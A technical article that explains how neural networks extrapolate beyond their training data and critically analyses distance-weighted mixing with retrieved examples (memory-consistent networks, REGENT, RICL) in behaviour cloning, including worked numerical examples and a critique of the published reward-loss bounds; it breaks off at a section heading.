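# Constraining neural network extrapolation with retrieved examples and memory

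## What neural networks do away from their training data

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples, each a pair of an input and its correct output. This procedure does not fix the output for inputs unlike any of the examples, but the network still returns an answer for them in the same format. One family of methods ties each output to stored training examples, so that the distance to the nearest example bounds how far the output can deviate from them. Judging these methods requires knowing how an unconstrained network behaves far from its training data, and that behavior is more regular than is often assumed.

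### Distance from the data, and distribution shift

Extrapolation is prediction at an input far from every training example. An input counts as far if its distance d to the nearest training example, under a chosen distance function, exceeds a chosen threshold. Distribution shift is a property of whole datasets. It occurs when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, and an input from the new distribution is an out-of-distribution input. In covariate shift, the form that researchers study most, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule that links inputs to correct outputs stays the same.

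Distribution shift and distance from the training data can each occur without the other. A classifier trained on photographs of every dog breed and tested only on poodles faces a shifted distribution, though every poodle has close neighbours in the training set. An ordinary draw from an unchanged distribution can fall in a thinly sampled region, far from any training example. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) similarly distinguishes extrapolation, which concerns points well beyond the region that the training data cover, from domain adaptation, the field that deals with shifted test data. Work in that field often assumes that test inputs stay within the covered region.

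A competing definition, which needs no threshold, uses the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex region that contains them all (in two dimensions, the area inside a rubber band stretched around them). A prediction is interpolation inside the hull and extrapolation outside it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adopted this definition and noted that, with high-dimensional data, new points fall outside the hull even when the distribution has not changed.

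Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun made that consequence their main argument in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021). They start from a theorem about N points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies inside the hull of those points tends to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N falls below it. At d = 100 that threshold is about 11 trillion examples (the theorem holds in the limit, so this is only a guide), and a small colour image has 3,072 dimensions. Using learned features instead of pixels hardly helps. With 10 randomly chosen features from a pretrained image network, 90 to 95 percent of test images lay inside the hull of the training set, but with 30 features the share was 14 percent for handwritten digits and at most 1 percent for two sets of photographs. Networks still classify such test images well, so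 lying outside the hull can't be what makes them fail. Balestriero and colleagues ended by asking for a better geometric definition of extrapolation.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) offers evidence that distance to the nearest training example predicts whether a classifier gets a test image right better than hull membership does. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128-unit last hidden layer of several small image classifiers to a handful of numbers. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifiers' accuracy, and nearly all test points lay inside the hull in that compressed space. With 16 numbers only about half did, so the two predictors could be compared directly. Distance had the larger effect, and the effect of hull membership was inconsistent across networks. The evidence covers only two easy datasets,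 and the pattern did not hold for the weakest networks under some distance measures.

If the training data form a ring, the centre is inside their convex hull but far from every example, while a point just past the outer edge is outside the hull but close to an example. Distance to the nearest example distinguishes these cases and varies continuously, so a formula can use it to adjust an output gradually.

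The weakness of measuring an input's distance from the training data is that the distance depends on how the input is represented. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network on sin(x) between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. Given raw x, the network produced a curve that eventually levelled off, with a relative error of 156 percent. Given the pair (sin x, cos x), the same architecture had an error of 0.3 percent, because the test inputs then fall on the same circle as the training inputs and are no longer far from them.

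### Straight lines and constants

Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from such units is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and applies one linear formula in each. The outermost regions extend forever, so every ReLU network must eventually continue along straight lines. To find out how soon this happens, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained networks on a range of nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range, along rays from the origin. The fit was almost perfect every time (R² above 0.99), so the networks became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training data.

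Their theorem covers an idealised two-layer network with infinite width and infinitesimally small training steps. At distance t along any ray, the slope of the prediction differs from a constant by an amount that shrinks like 1/t. ReLU networks can therefore match only targets that are nearly linear along rays, and in the experiments they failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. They extrapolated linear targets well when the training data covered all directions from the origin, and much worse when some directions were missing.

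A ReLU network fitted to x² on the interval from −3 to 3 continues in a nearly straight line outside it. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so the network roughly follows 6x − 9. It returns about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and about 63 at x = 12, where the true value is 144. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, ran this fit with three kinds of unit. A network of sigmoid units, which flatten at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A GELU unit, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is standard in transformers (the architecture behind most language models), flattens on one side, but 14 of the 15 GELU networks in a further test grew without limit on both sides. All three kinds of network had fitted the training interval almost exactly, and the choice of unit determined what they did outside it. Aguilar and colleagues prove that the training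 data could not have determined this.

Large image and text models mostly show a different pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that their predictions drift towards one fixed value as the inputs become less familiar. That value is close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best single answer for a model that ignores its input:

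f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ Loss(f, yᵢ)

For squared error, f* is the average training output, which would be 3 in the x² example if the training inputs were spread evenly. For classification, f* is the frequency of each class in the training data.

The study covered eight datasets, convolutional and transformer networks, and three loss functions. For each test set, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, and used its average confidence to score how far the distribution had shifted. The higher the score, the closer the network's predictions came to the constant f*. They explain that training inputs produce internal features that align with the weights, while unfamiliar inputs produce features that align less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless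 of input. In the trained networks, the biases alone produced an output close to f*.

The drift is a tendency with known exceptions. When digits were altered to fool a classifier, its predictions moved further from the constant. A network that estimates age from photographs drifted as expected under blur, but it predicted ever higher ages as speckled noise increased. Kang and colleagues guess that this is because speckle looks like wrinkles. The study's score also compares whole datasets, so a designer can't rely on it for any single input at a given distance from the nearest example.

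Rocha and colleagues expect outputs to grow in a straight line away from the training data when a network has unbounded numerical outputs, few input dimensions and no normalisation layers (which rescale the signal inside a network). They expect constant outputs when the output is a set of probabilities, when normalisation bounds the signal, or when the input has very many dimensions. Normalisation can't be essential for constant outputs, since Kang and colleagues saw the same shrinking signal in networks without it. How an input differs from the training data probably matters too. Xu and colleagues moved inputs outward along a ray without limit, whereas a blurred photograph or a pencil sketch keeps its pixel values in the ordinary range. For a controller that maps a dozen joint angles to motor commands, it is safer to plan for straight-line growth.

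Neither pattern is always a failure. A ReLU network whose training data includes the corner of |x| continues the function almost perfectly, because |x| is a straight line on either side of the corner. *Into the danger zone* (2026) points to a growing body of work in scientific computing where trained networks generalise much further than pessimistic guarantees imply, and asks what assumptions about the target function make that possible. The successes do seem to depend on such assumptions. When Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on x² between 1 and 2 and tested it between 2 and 10, its error was 85 percent. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of the same data was off by about 3 percent, but choosing to take logarithms required already suspecting a power law.

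### Nearest neighbours and stored examples

Without such knowledge, one can rely on what the examples contain. Nearest-neighbour prediction keeps a set of memories, called the codebook, each of which pairs an input with its output. It finds the memory whose input is closest to the new input and returns that memory's output. If the closest memory is at x = 3, the prediction for x² is 9 whether the new input is 6, 60 or 6,000.

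That answer is worse at 6 than the ReLU network's 27. The method's advantage is that it returns only values in the codebook, so a designer can list every possible output in advance. However, its prediction jumps wherever the nearest memory changes, and between memories it can't capture a trend that a network would learn easily.

A standard neural network is a parametric model, which means that it stores what it learned in a fixed set of weights and doesn't use the training examples after training ends. A semi-parametric model combines trained weights with stored examples. *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) presents one that acts mostly like a nearest-neighbour predictor close to its stored examples and mostly like a network with bounded outputs far from them. The blend of the two depends on the input's distance from the stored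 examples.

An ordinary network's output also depends on comparisons with its training examples, in a sense, so it differs from a network with a codebook a little less than it seems to. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends a 2020 result by Pedro Domingos, who showed that the output of a network trained by gradient descent equals its output before training plus a weighted sum over the training examples. An example gets a large weight if, during training, adjusting the network's parameters to change its output on that example would also have changed its output on the new input. This measure of similarity emerges from training, and inputs that are far apart in ordinary distance can count as close under it. A codebook makes the similarity explicit and lets the designer set it.

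### Why rare errors matter in control

Much of the work on such constraints concerns behaviour cloning, the simplest way to teach a machine a task by demonstration. An expert drives a car or steers a robot arm while a computer records each state and the expert's action. Supervised training then teaches a network to output the expert's action for each state. The trained network is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. When the policy runs, its own actions determine which states come next, and these on-policy states may not resemble the recorded ones.

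Two driving policies can have the same average steering error but drive very differently. Suppose each issues ten steering commands a second for 100 seconds. Policy A is off by 0.05 degrees on every command, alternately to the left and to the right. Policy B matches the driver exactly except during one second, beside some unfamiliar road markings, when it turns the front wheels 5 degrees too far to the right. Both average 0.05 degrees of error. Car A wobbles imperceptibly, while car B, at 36 km/h and with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, ends that second about 1.6 metres to the right of its path and pointing nearly 19 degrees away from it. Its camera now shows the verge at an angle that no careful driver recorded, so its next commands are extrapolations too. Squared error would distinguish the two policies, but only if the test recordings included those markings.

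*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error on recorded data can differ greatly in how well they drive.

A small mistake leads the policy into unfamiliar states, where it errs more, a spiral called compounding error. Researchers have known of it since Dean Pomerleau's driving experiments of 1988, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) traces it to the same cause, observations unlike any in the expert's recordings. As a rough estimate, suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each of H steps and never recovers. An error at step t spoils the remaining H − t steps, so the expected loss is about εH²/2. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, that is 5 spoiled steps per run, against 0.1 if each error spoiled only its own step. *Provably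 Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) credits Ross and Bagnell with proving a bound of this order in 2010. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), no algorithm can avoid the H² factor without further assumptions, even if it can query the expert along the way.

The error can be worse when actions are continuous, such as steering angles and motor torques. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that it can grow exponentially with the number of steps even in a system that is stable by itself, because feedback between the system and an imperfect policy causes instability. Expert recordings with good coverage avoid the problem, and preliminary evidence suggests that more complex policies may too. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements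 in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that changing the learning procedure alone can't prevent exponential growth, and instead studies how the policy executes its actions and how the expert collects the data.

A constraint based on stored examples addresses another part of the problem, the size of the error a policy can make in an unfamiliar state. Its designer must choose what determines the output near the data and what determines it far away. Near the data, the choice is between the stored action, which an expert took in almost the same state, and the network, which may have smoothed out noise in the recordings. Far away, the nearest stored action may no longer fit the situation, and the network may be extrapolating in a straight line to an unsuitable action.

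## How distance-weighted mixing with stored examples works

The memory-consistent neural network that Sridhar and colleagues proposed in 2023 always combines the output stored with the nearest example and the network's own prediction, with weights that depend on the input's distance to that example. Most of the strengths and weaknesses of this distance-weighted mixing follow from one short formula.

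### The formula

For an input x, the model's output is

f(x) = w·a + (1 − w)·L·σ(g(x)), where w = e^(−λd)

Here d is the distance from x to the nearest memory, and a is the output stored with that memory. The memory weight w is the share of the output that comes from a. It equals 1 when x coincides with a memory and halves each time the distance grows by 0.69/λ, where λ is the decay rate. Interpreting a value of λ therefore requires knowing the units in which the designer measures distance.

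The network's raw output g(x) could be any number. The function σ squashes it to between −1 and 1, and the output limit L scales that range to [−L, L]. In their conference slides, Sridhar and colleagues describe λ as a knob for the rate of change and say the second term has an amplitude knob.

The definition allows tanh or any similar function for σ. Sridhar and colleagues used a plain clip in their experiments, which leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and replaces anything outside with the nearer end of the interval. Once the raw output is outside the interval, small changes to the network's weights no longer change the result, so training gets no signal from that example. They therefore switched the clip off for the first 100 of a million training steps, so that the network could adjust to the stored actions.

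When the output is a list of numbers, such as the 24 to 30 commands for a simulated robot hand, the formula applies to each number separately with the same w.

Training compares f(x), rather than g(x), with the expert's action. A small change in g(x) changes f(x) by at most (1 − w)·L times as much, so examples close to a memory have little influence on the network's weights, and the memories themselves have none. The network learns mainly from examples some distance from every memory, but it affects the output most even farther away, where there may have been no training examples.

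### Cones around the memories

Subtracting a from both sides of the formula gives

f(x) − a = (1 − w)·(L·σ(g(x)) − a)

The network's term L·σ(g(x)) always lies between −L and L, so it differs from the stored output a by at most L + |a|. The mixed output therefore differs from a by at most (1 − w)(L + |a|). This bound doesn't depend on training, so it would hold even for a network with random weights.

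For example, suppose a model with one input and one output has two memories at (0, 0.5) and (4, −0.5), with λ = 0.5 and L = 1. At x = 1 the nearest memory is the one at 0, so d = 1 and w = e^(−0.5), about 0.61. The stored output contributes 0.61 × 0.5, or about 0.30, and the network can add or subtract at most 0.39, so the output must lie between −0.09 and 0.70.

| x | Nearest memory | d | w | Permitted range |
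|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 only |
| 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.17 to 0.61 |
| 1 | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.61 | −0.09 to 0.70 |
| just below 2 | (0, 0.5) | 2 | 0.37 | −0.45 to 0.82 |
| just above 2 | (4, −0.5) | 2 | 0.37 | −0.82 to 0.45 |
| 4 | (4, −0.5) | 0 | 1 | −0.5 only |
| 10 | (4, −0.5) | 6 | 0.05 | −0.98 to 0.93 |

On a graph, the permitted range is a single point at each memory and widens on both sides, like two cones joined at their tips. Close to a memory, 1 − w is roughly λd, so the edges of the cones are almost straight. Near the memory at 0, the output can rise by at most about 0.25 per unit of distance, which is λ(L − a), and fall by at most about 0.75, which is λ(L + a). The cones are lopsided because the stored value, 0.5, is closer to the upper limit of 1 than to the lower limit of −1. Further out, the edges flatten towards L and −L.

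The cones can also exclude correct answers. If the expert's action fell from 0.5 to 0 between x = 0 and x = 0.5, the network could not reproduce it with any weights, because the lowest permitted output at x = 0.5 is 0.17. Sridhar and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable because experts do not make sudden unbounded jumps in their actions. That seems right for steering along a road but is less clear for grasping, where a gripper may go from open to closed between two nearly identical states.

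Setting λ to 0 makes w equal to 1 everywhere, and the model becomes a pure nearest-neighbour predictor. In the example, it would return −0.5 at x = 10 and at every other point beyond 2. As λ goes to infinity, w goes to 0 everywhere except at the memories, and only the network's term remains. Sridhar and colleagues call this case a vanilla deep neural network, although the clip and the limit L still apply.

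### How the constraint loosens with distance

At x = 10, the permitted range covers 95 percent of the interval from −1 to 1, so the nearest memory excludes almost nothing and only the limit L still constrains the output. In general, the permitted range covers a fraction 1 − w of the full interval. It covers half at d = 0.69/λ and 95 percent at d = 3/λ, which are distances of about 1.4 and 6 in the example.

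The limit does little to make outputs far from the memories sensible. Suppose the network's raw output follows the straight line through the two memories, 0.5 − 0.25x. At x = 10 this is −2, which σ clips to −1, and the mixed output is about −0.98, the lowest the model could return at this point. A ReLU network whose raw output keeps changing linearly will generally end up at one of the two limits, which for a controller could mean full steering lock or maximum torque.

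L also has to be tighter than the machine's existing limits to have any effect. In the 2023 experiments, the robot actions already ran from −1 to 1, and Sridhar and colleagues set L to 1. The constraint therefore excluded none of the robot's possible actions far from the memories. In a version that used a transformer to process sequences of states, they replaced σ(g) with 2σ(g/2), which loosened the limit on the network part from L to 2L.

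So distance-weighted mixing controls the output near the data but only clamps it far away. Even the region where it controls the output is fairly small. In the example, the input has to lie within 0.14 of the memory to guarantee an output within 0.1 of the stored value of 0.5.

The formula might have prevented the driving policy from steering 5 degrees too far beside unfamiliar road markings. If the front wheels can turn 35 degrees either way and point straight ahead in the nearest memory, then L is 35, a is 0, and the network can turn the wheels by at most 35(1 − w) degrees. This rules out a 5-degree error only if w is above about 0.86. Whether w would have been that high depends on λ and on how far the markings moved the camera image from the nearest memory.

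Controlling small departures may still help a lot, because compounding error usually starts close to the recorded states, where the formula holds the policy to roughly what the expert did. If this postpones the first serious mistake, the policy meets fewer unfamiliar states. Under further assumptions, Sridhar and colleagues use the cones to bound the total reward the policy loses. But the formula does not bring the policy back once it is far from the recorded states.

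### The jump between neighbouring memories

At x = 2, the two memories in the example are equally close, and the nearest one switches. Just below 2, the stored output contributes 0.37 × 0.5, or 0.18. Just above 2, it contributes −0.18. If the network's output stays the same, the model's output jumps by 0.37. In general, the jump is w·|a₁ − a₂|, where a₁ and a₂ are the two stored outputs. A pure nearest-neighbour predictor would jump by the full difference of 1, so mixing makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove it.

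More training can't remove the jump at x = 2 either, at least for a continuous network that receives only x. Suppose the correct function is the straight line through the two memories, which passes through 0 at x = 2. To match it, the network's term L·σ(g(x)) has to be −0.29 just below 2 and +0.29 just above. A continuous network can only approximate this with a very steep rise. An ordinary network could learn the straight line easily, but adding the stored outputs means the network has to learn a discontinuous function instead.

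Adding memories has two opposing effects on the size of the jumps. The boundary between two neighboring memories moves closer to both, which raises w there, but their stored outputs are usually more alike. If the expert acts similarly in similar states, the second effect should outweigh the first and the jumps should shrink. The jumps may not shrink if the demonstrations conflict. In the recordings that Sridhar and colleagues used for a hammering task, some people moved the hammer above the bolt before hitting it and others moved it below. Two memories from such recordings could lie close together with very different actions, and the output would jump by almost the whole difference between those actions.

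### Versions for discrete outputs

Averaging makes sense for steering angles, but there is no action halfway between two buttons on a game controller. For discrete actions, the usual solution is to average probabilities. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, did this for a single agent that plays games and controls simulated robots. REGENT is a transformer that receives the current state together with the 19 nearest stored states and their actions. For each possible action k, its probability is

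P(k) = w·R(k) + (1 − w)·S(k)

S comes from the softmax function, which turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With N possible actions, R gives the nearest stored action a probability of 1 − d(N − 1)/N and each of the others d/N. REGENT scales the distance d to between 0 and 1 by dividing each distance by the 95th percentile of the distances in that environment's demonstrations and capping the result at 1. At d = 0, R puts all its probability on the stored action, and at d = 1 it gives every action the same probability.

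The softening reduces the stored action's advantage over any other action from w to w(1 − d). With λ = 10, the value REGENT uses, this makes little practical difference because w is already down to 0.007 at d = 0.5.

For continuous actions, REGENT keeps the earlier formula but sets L to 10 as well. With these settings, the formula hardly constrains the network. At d = 0.01, one percent of the maximum distance, the network can already add or subtract 0.95, which is nearly half the range if actions run from −1 to 1.

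*RICL* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) adds the mixing to a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. The model produces a short stretch of motion as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces text. RICL finds the four stored moments whose overhead camera images most resemble the current one and adds them to the model's input. It then mixes the action tokens from the nearest of the four into the output, position by position. Each retrieved token is one-hot, so it has probability 1 and every other token has probability 0. Here d is the distance between image features computed by DINOv2, a separate pretrained network, and λ is again 10.

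*RA-VLA* (2026) describes this step as a distance-weighted ensemble of the retrieved motion and the model's own output. That is a fair summary, but the averaging applies to token probabilities, so the robot executes the motion that the chosen tokens encode, not a blend of two motions.

With a one-hot retrieved token, mixing gives that token a probability of at least w and any other token at most 1 − w. If the model picks the most probable token, it will therefore pick the retrieved one whenever w exceeds 0.5, whatever the network predicts. For λ = 10, this happens when d is below 0.069. For REGENT's softened version, the condition is w > 1/(2 − d), which for the same λ holds when d is below about 0.066, regardless of the number of actions.

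Beyond that distance, another token can receive a higher mixed probability than the retrieved token if the network's probability for it exceeds the network's probability for the retrieved token by more than w/(1 − w).

| d | w at λ = 10 | Lead that another token needs in the network's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 | more than 1, so it can't win |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
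| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

At d = 0.1 the memory has considerable influence. At d = 0.3 it does little more than break near-ties, and at d = 0.5 it has almost no effect. Whether 0.3 is a large distance depends on the scale of the image features, so reusing λ = 10 with different features gives a different constraint.

Loosening the constraint helps when retrieval finds nothing similar, because the model can fall back on what it learned before. When Sridhar and colleagues filled RICL's store with unrelated demonstrations, the model did as well on three familiar tasks as the original model without retrieval. A value of w close to 0 could explain this, although the model may also have learned to ignore irrelevant examples.

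If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, the guarantee for a single token weakens over a sequence. At d = 0.05, each retrieved token has a probability of at least 0.61, but the guaranteed probability of ten in a row is only 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.7 percent. A sequence that is partly retrieved and partly generated may also encode a motion that resembles neither source. More generally, the discrete versions limit how much probability the network can move away from the retrieved action, but unlike the cones, they don't limit how much the chosen action can differ from it.

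All versions also hold the output to the stored action, even when that action is wrong. Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VICTR* that similar-looking images often come from different stages of a task. For example, a gripper that has just released a cup may look much like one approaching it, but it should move in the opposite direction.

When the store holds demonstrations of several tasks, the nearest example can come from the wrong one. Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Retrieval Help?* that 87.2 percent of the examples retrieved by image came from the right task in states from an expert's run, but only 51.8 percent did in on-policy states. Retrieval regularly confused putting a bowl in a cabinet's bottom drawer with putting it on top of the cabinet. If an image from the wrong task is within a distance of 0.069, a one-hot retrieved token gets the highest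 probability regardless of the instruction. Examples from another task aren't always harmful, though. Liu and colleagues describe one successful run in which most of the retrieved examples came from three related tasks at first and from the right one only later.

### Does the network learn a correction?

In *REGENT*, Sridhar and colleagues hypothesise that mixing helps the network in unfamiliar environments because predicting only the residual, the difference between the retrieved action and the right one, is easier than predicting the whole action. In *RICL*, Sridhar and colleagues similarly suggest that a model they trained further on the retrieved demonstrations can use its whole capacity to interpolate among the retrieved examples because it doesn't have to memorise them.

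The formula supports this only in part. The output can be written as a + (1 − w)(L·σ(g(x)) − a), which is the stored action plus a correction, and any error in the network's term is multiplied by 1 − w. In the two-memory example, an error of 0.2 in the network's term at x = 1 becomes 0.08 in the output.

To leave the stored action unchanged, the network has to return that same action, not just a correction to it. If it returns 0 at x = 1, the mixed output is 0.30 instead of the stored 0.5, and to lower the output to 0.25 it has to return −0.14. A network that receives only x has to learn to predict from it which memory is nearest and what that memory contains. REGENT and RICL receive the retrieved actions as inputs, so they could learn to copy the nearest one and adjust it. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for them than for the original memory-consistent network, but they would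 still have to learn to copy.

Mixing also helps little beyond a short distance from the stored examples. With λ = 10, the network supplies 95 percent of the output at d = 0.3, so it has to predict nearly the whole action there.

The main evidence for the hypothesis is the report in *REGENT* that, without the mixing, the agent acts like a random one in unseen environments. But there may be a simpler explanation, because an agent that just replayed the nearest stored action, with no network, was already a strong baseline in the same environments. Perhaps the retrieved action accounts for most of the agent's performance wherever there is a close match, and the network learns no general skill of correcting it.

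A model can also benefit from retrieved actions without a formula that forces it to use them. Macesanu and colleagues' system gives the model the retrieved example only as an input. It succeeded on 23.8 percent of attempts at unseen real-world tasks, compared with 6.2 percent for a fine-tuned model without retrieval. This comparison does not show whether mixing would have helped further.

Success rates can't show what the network computes. *ICI-VLA* (2026) makes this point about its own training method, which also uses retrieved demonstrations. Removing a component showed how much performance depended on it, but not whether the network computes an explicit residual. A more direct test would change the retrieved action while keeping the state and d fixed. If the network has learned to correct what it retrieves, its own term should change too.

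## What the mixing guarantees, and when the guarantee says nothing

The cones limit how far a single output can lie from a stored action, but someone who deploys a policy wants to know how much worse than the expert it can do over a whole run. Sridhar and colleagues derive a bound on this gap for the memory-consistent network from one number, the largest distance from any possible state to its nearest memory.

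### The most isolated state

Every possible state has a nearest memory. The most isolated state is the one whose nearest memory is farthest away, and D is that distance:

D = max over states s of (min over memories m of d(s, m))

In the earlier example, with memories at 0 and 4, D is 2 if the states run from 0 to 4 (the most isolated state is x = 2). If the states run from 0 to 10, D is 6.

The width lemma uses D to limit how much two models can disagree. Suppose they have different networks, g₁ and g₂, but the same codebook, decay rate λ and output limit L. The stored action contributes the same amount w·a to both outputs, so it cancels:

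f₁(x) − f₂(x) = (1 − w)·L·(σ(g₁(x)) − σ(g₂(x)))

Two values of σ differ by at most 2, and 1 − w is at most 1 − e^(−λD) because no state is farther than D from a memory. Therefore

|f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ 2L(1 − e^(−λD))

With λ = 0.5 and L = 1, the two models can differ by at most 1.26 if the states extend to 4, and by at most 1.90 if they extend to 10. Two ordinary networks clipped to the same limits could differ by up to 2.

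### From width to lost reward

The lemma compares two models, and both could be wrong. To apply it to the expert, Sridhar and colleagues assume realizability, meaning that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the expert's policy. The expert is then one of the two models, so the trained policy can't differ from it by more than the width.

The next step requires discrete actions and a policy that outputs a probability for each one. In a given state, the total variation distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If there are |A| actions and each probability differs by at most 2L(1 − e^(−λD)), this distance is at most |A|·L·(1 − e^(−λD)).

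The last step is a lemma from *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, which holds for any policy if each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. If the total variation distance between the policy and the expert, averaged over the expert's own states, is at most ε, the policy loses at most min{H, H²ε} over H steps. Until the policy first departs from the expert's actions, it visits the same states as the expert. Its chance of departing at some point is therefore at most Hε, and a run in which it departs can lose at most H. Substituting the distance from the previous step for ε gives

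lost reward ≤ min{H, H²·|A|·L·(1 − e^(−λD))}

In *REGENT*, Sridhar and colleagues prove a simpler version. The agent's network already returns probabilities that add up to 1, so two agents with the same retrieved examples have a total variation distance of at most 1 − w. The factors |A| and L drop out:

lost reward ≤ min{H, H²(1 − e^(−λD))}

### Putting numbers into the bound

No policy can lose more than H when each step is worth at most 1, so a bound of H is trivial. The memory-consistent network's bound improves on it only if 1 − e^(−λD) is below 1/(H·|A|·L). For 100 steps, four actions and L = 1, λD must be below about 0.0025, so the memories would have to supply more than 99.75 percent of the output in every possible state.

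| Steps H | Largest D for a useful bound, memory-consistent network (λ = 0.1, four actions, L = 1) | Largest D for a useful bound, REGENT (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |

Sridhar and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in most of their 2023 experiments, after rescaling each input to a standard deviation of 1. Twenty memories are enough to bring every point on a line of length 1 within 0.025 of a memory. A ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs at least 4 × 10¹⁵ memories, because balls of radius 0.025 around them have to cover the cube. The human demonstrations for each robot-hand task contained 5,000 steps, and the codebook held about a tenth of them.

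REGENT's bound is even less likely to be useful. Some distances in the demonstrations already reach the cap of 1, so D, the maximum over all possible states, will almost always be 1. For a run of 100 steps, the second term in the bound is then about 10,000, a hundred times the trivial value. More demonstrations may not help, because they also change the 95th percentile that sets the distance scale.

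Adding memories without removing any can never increase D, so it can never make the bound worse. D depends on the largest gap in coverage, so a few new memories in the largest gaps reduce it, while a hundred next to existing ones leave it unchanged. *REGENT* reports that performance improved with more demonstrations, as the theorem predicts, but this is weak confirmation because more demonstrations help almost any imitation method.

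### What the proofs assume

Setting λ to 0 makes both bounds equal to 0, even for a codebook with a single memory, where the policy repeats one stored action forever. This happens because the model class at λ = 0 contains only the nearest-neighbour policy. The realizability assumption then requires the expert to be that policy, so copying it loses nothing. A smaller λ tightens the bounds by shrinking the set of experts to which they apply.

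The two-memory example shows how large this trade-off is. Suppose the expert follows the straight line from 0.5 at x = 0 to −0.5 at x = 4. The permitted range contains the whole line only if λ is at least about 0.203, and at that value 1 − w is still a third at x = 2. More generally, if two neighbouring memories store outputs that differ by Δ, the range can contain a continuous expert only if 1 − w is at least Δ/(2L + Δ) on the boundary between them. With L = 1, this bound falls below 0.0025 only if neighbouring memories store outputs within about 0.005 of each other.

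The conflict is worse for discrete actions, which the theorem covers, than for the continuous outputs in that calculation. With L = 1, the formula can give an action other than the stored one a probability of at most 1 − w, which is below 1 at any finite distance. A deterministic expert gives its chosen action a probability of 1, so the nearest-neighbour policy is the only deterministic expert that satisfies the assumption, whatever the value of λ. REGENT's softened probabilities never reach 1 away from a memory, so its class contains no deterministic expert. *REGENT* doesn't state a realizability assumption, but its proof needs one because it takes a lemma about two settings of the network's weights and applies it to the expert.

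Sridhar and colleagues do say that the network only has to capture the expert "with sufficient accuracy". But then the bound needs another term for the remaining mismatch. One can derive a version without the assumption from the same lemma. Let p be the share of the expert's states in which the nearest stored action is wrong. Where the stored action is right, a policy that mixes it in as one-hot departs from the expert with a probability of at most 1 − w. Where the stored action is wrong, the policy may err every time. Hence

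lost reward ≤ min{H, H²(p + average of 1 − w)}

The average is over the expert's states, so a few isolated states no longer dominate the result. At λ = 0 the bound becomes H²p, which is sensible for a nearest-neighbour policy. A designer can estimate both terms from recordings kept out of the codebook. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 in a 100-step run, the two terms would have to sum to at most 0.001, so even this version of the bound is hard to meet.

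Even more simply, a designer can measure how often the finished policy departs from the expert on held-out recordings and use that rate as ε. This counts only the mistakes the policy makes, not all those the formula permits, and it also works for an ordinary network. Sridhar and colleagues point out that an ordinary network has no comparable bound. That is true of guarantees that hold before training, but a designer with enough held-out recordings doesn't need one. Confirming an error rate of 0.001 takes several thousand recorded steps.

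None of this carries over easily to continuous actions, although all the tasks in the 2023 experiments had them. Sridhar and colleagues restrict the proof to discrete actions and offer it as intuition for the continuous case, which *REGENT* leaves to future work. The obstacle is the total variation distance, which is 1 if the expert steers by 0.500 and the policy by 0.501, the same as if they had steered in opposite directions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* notes that the guarantees for discrete actions rely on error measures that no learner can make small for a deterministic expert with continuous actions. It also shows that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps for smooth policies. Distance-weighted mixing jumps between memories, so that result doesn't strictly cover it, but there's no proof that the jumps prevent exponential growth.

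The proof for the memory-consistent network also assumes that the state space is closed and compact, which guarantees that D is finite. Joint angles with mechanical stops satisfy this. If a coordinate can grow without limit, so can D, and the bound becomes trivial. Camera images formally satisfy the assumption because pixel values have limits, but the state space then includes images of pure noise, which are far from every memory and make D large. A designer could restrict the state space to states the robot can reach, but would have to know which those are. The largest distance in a sample of states can only underestimate D, which makes the guarantee look stronger than it is.

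### Bounding the true function instead

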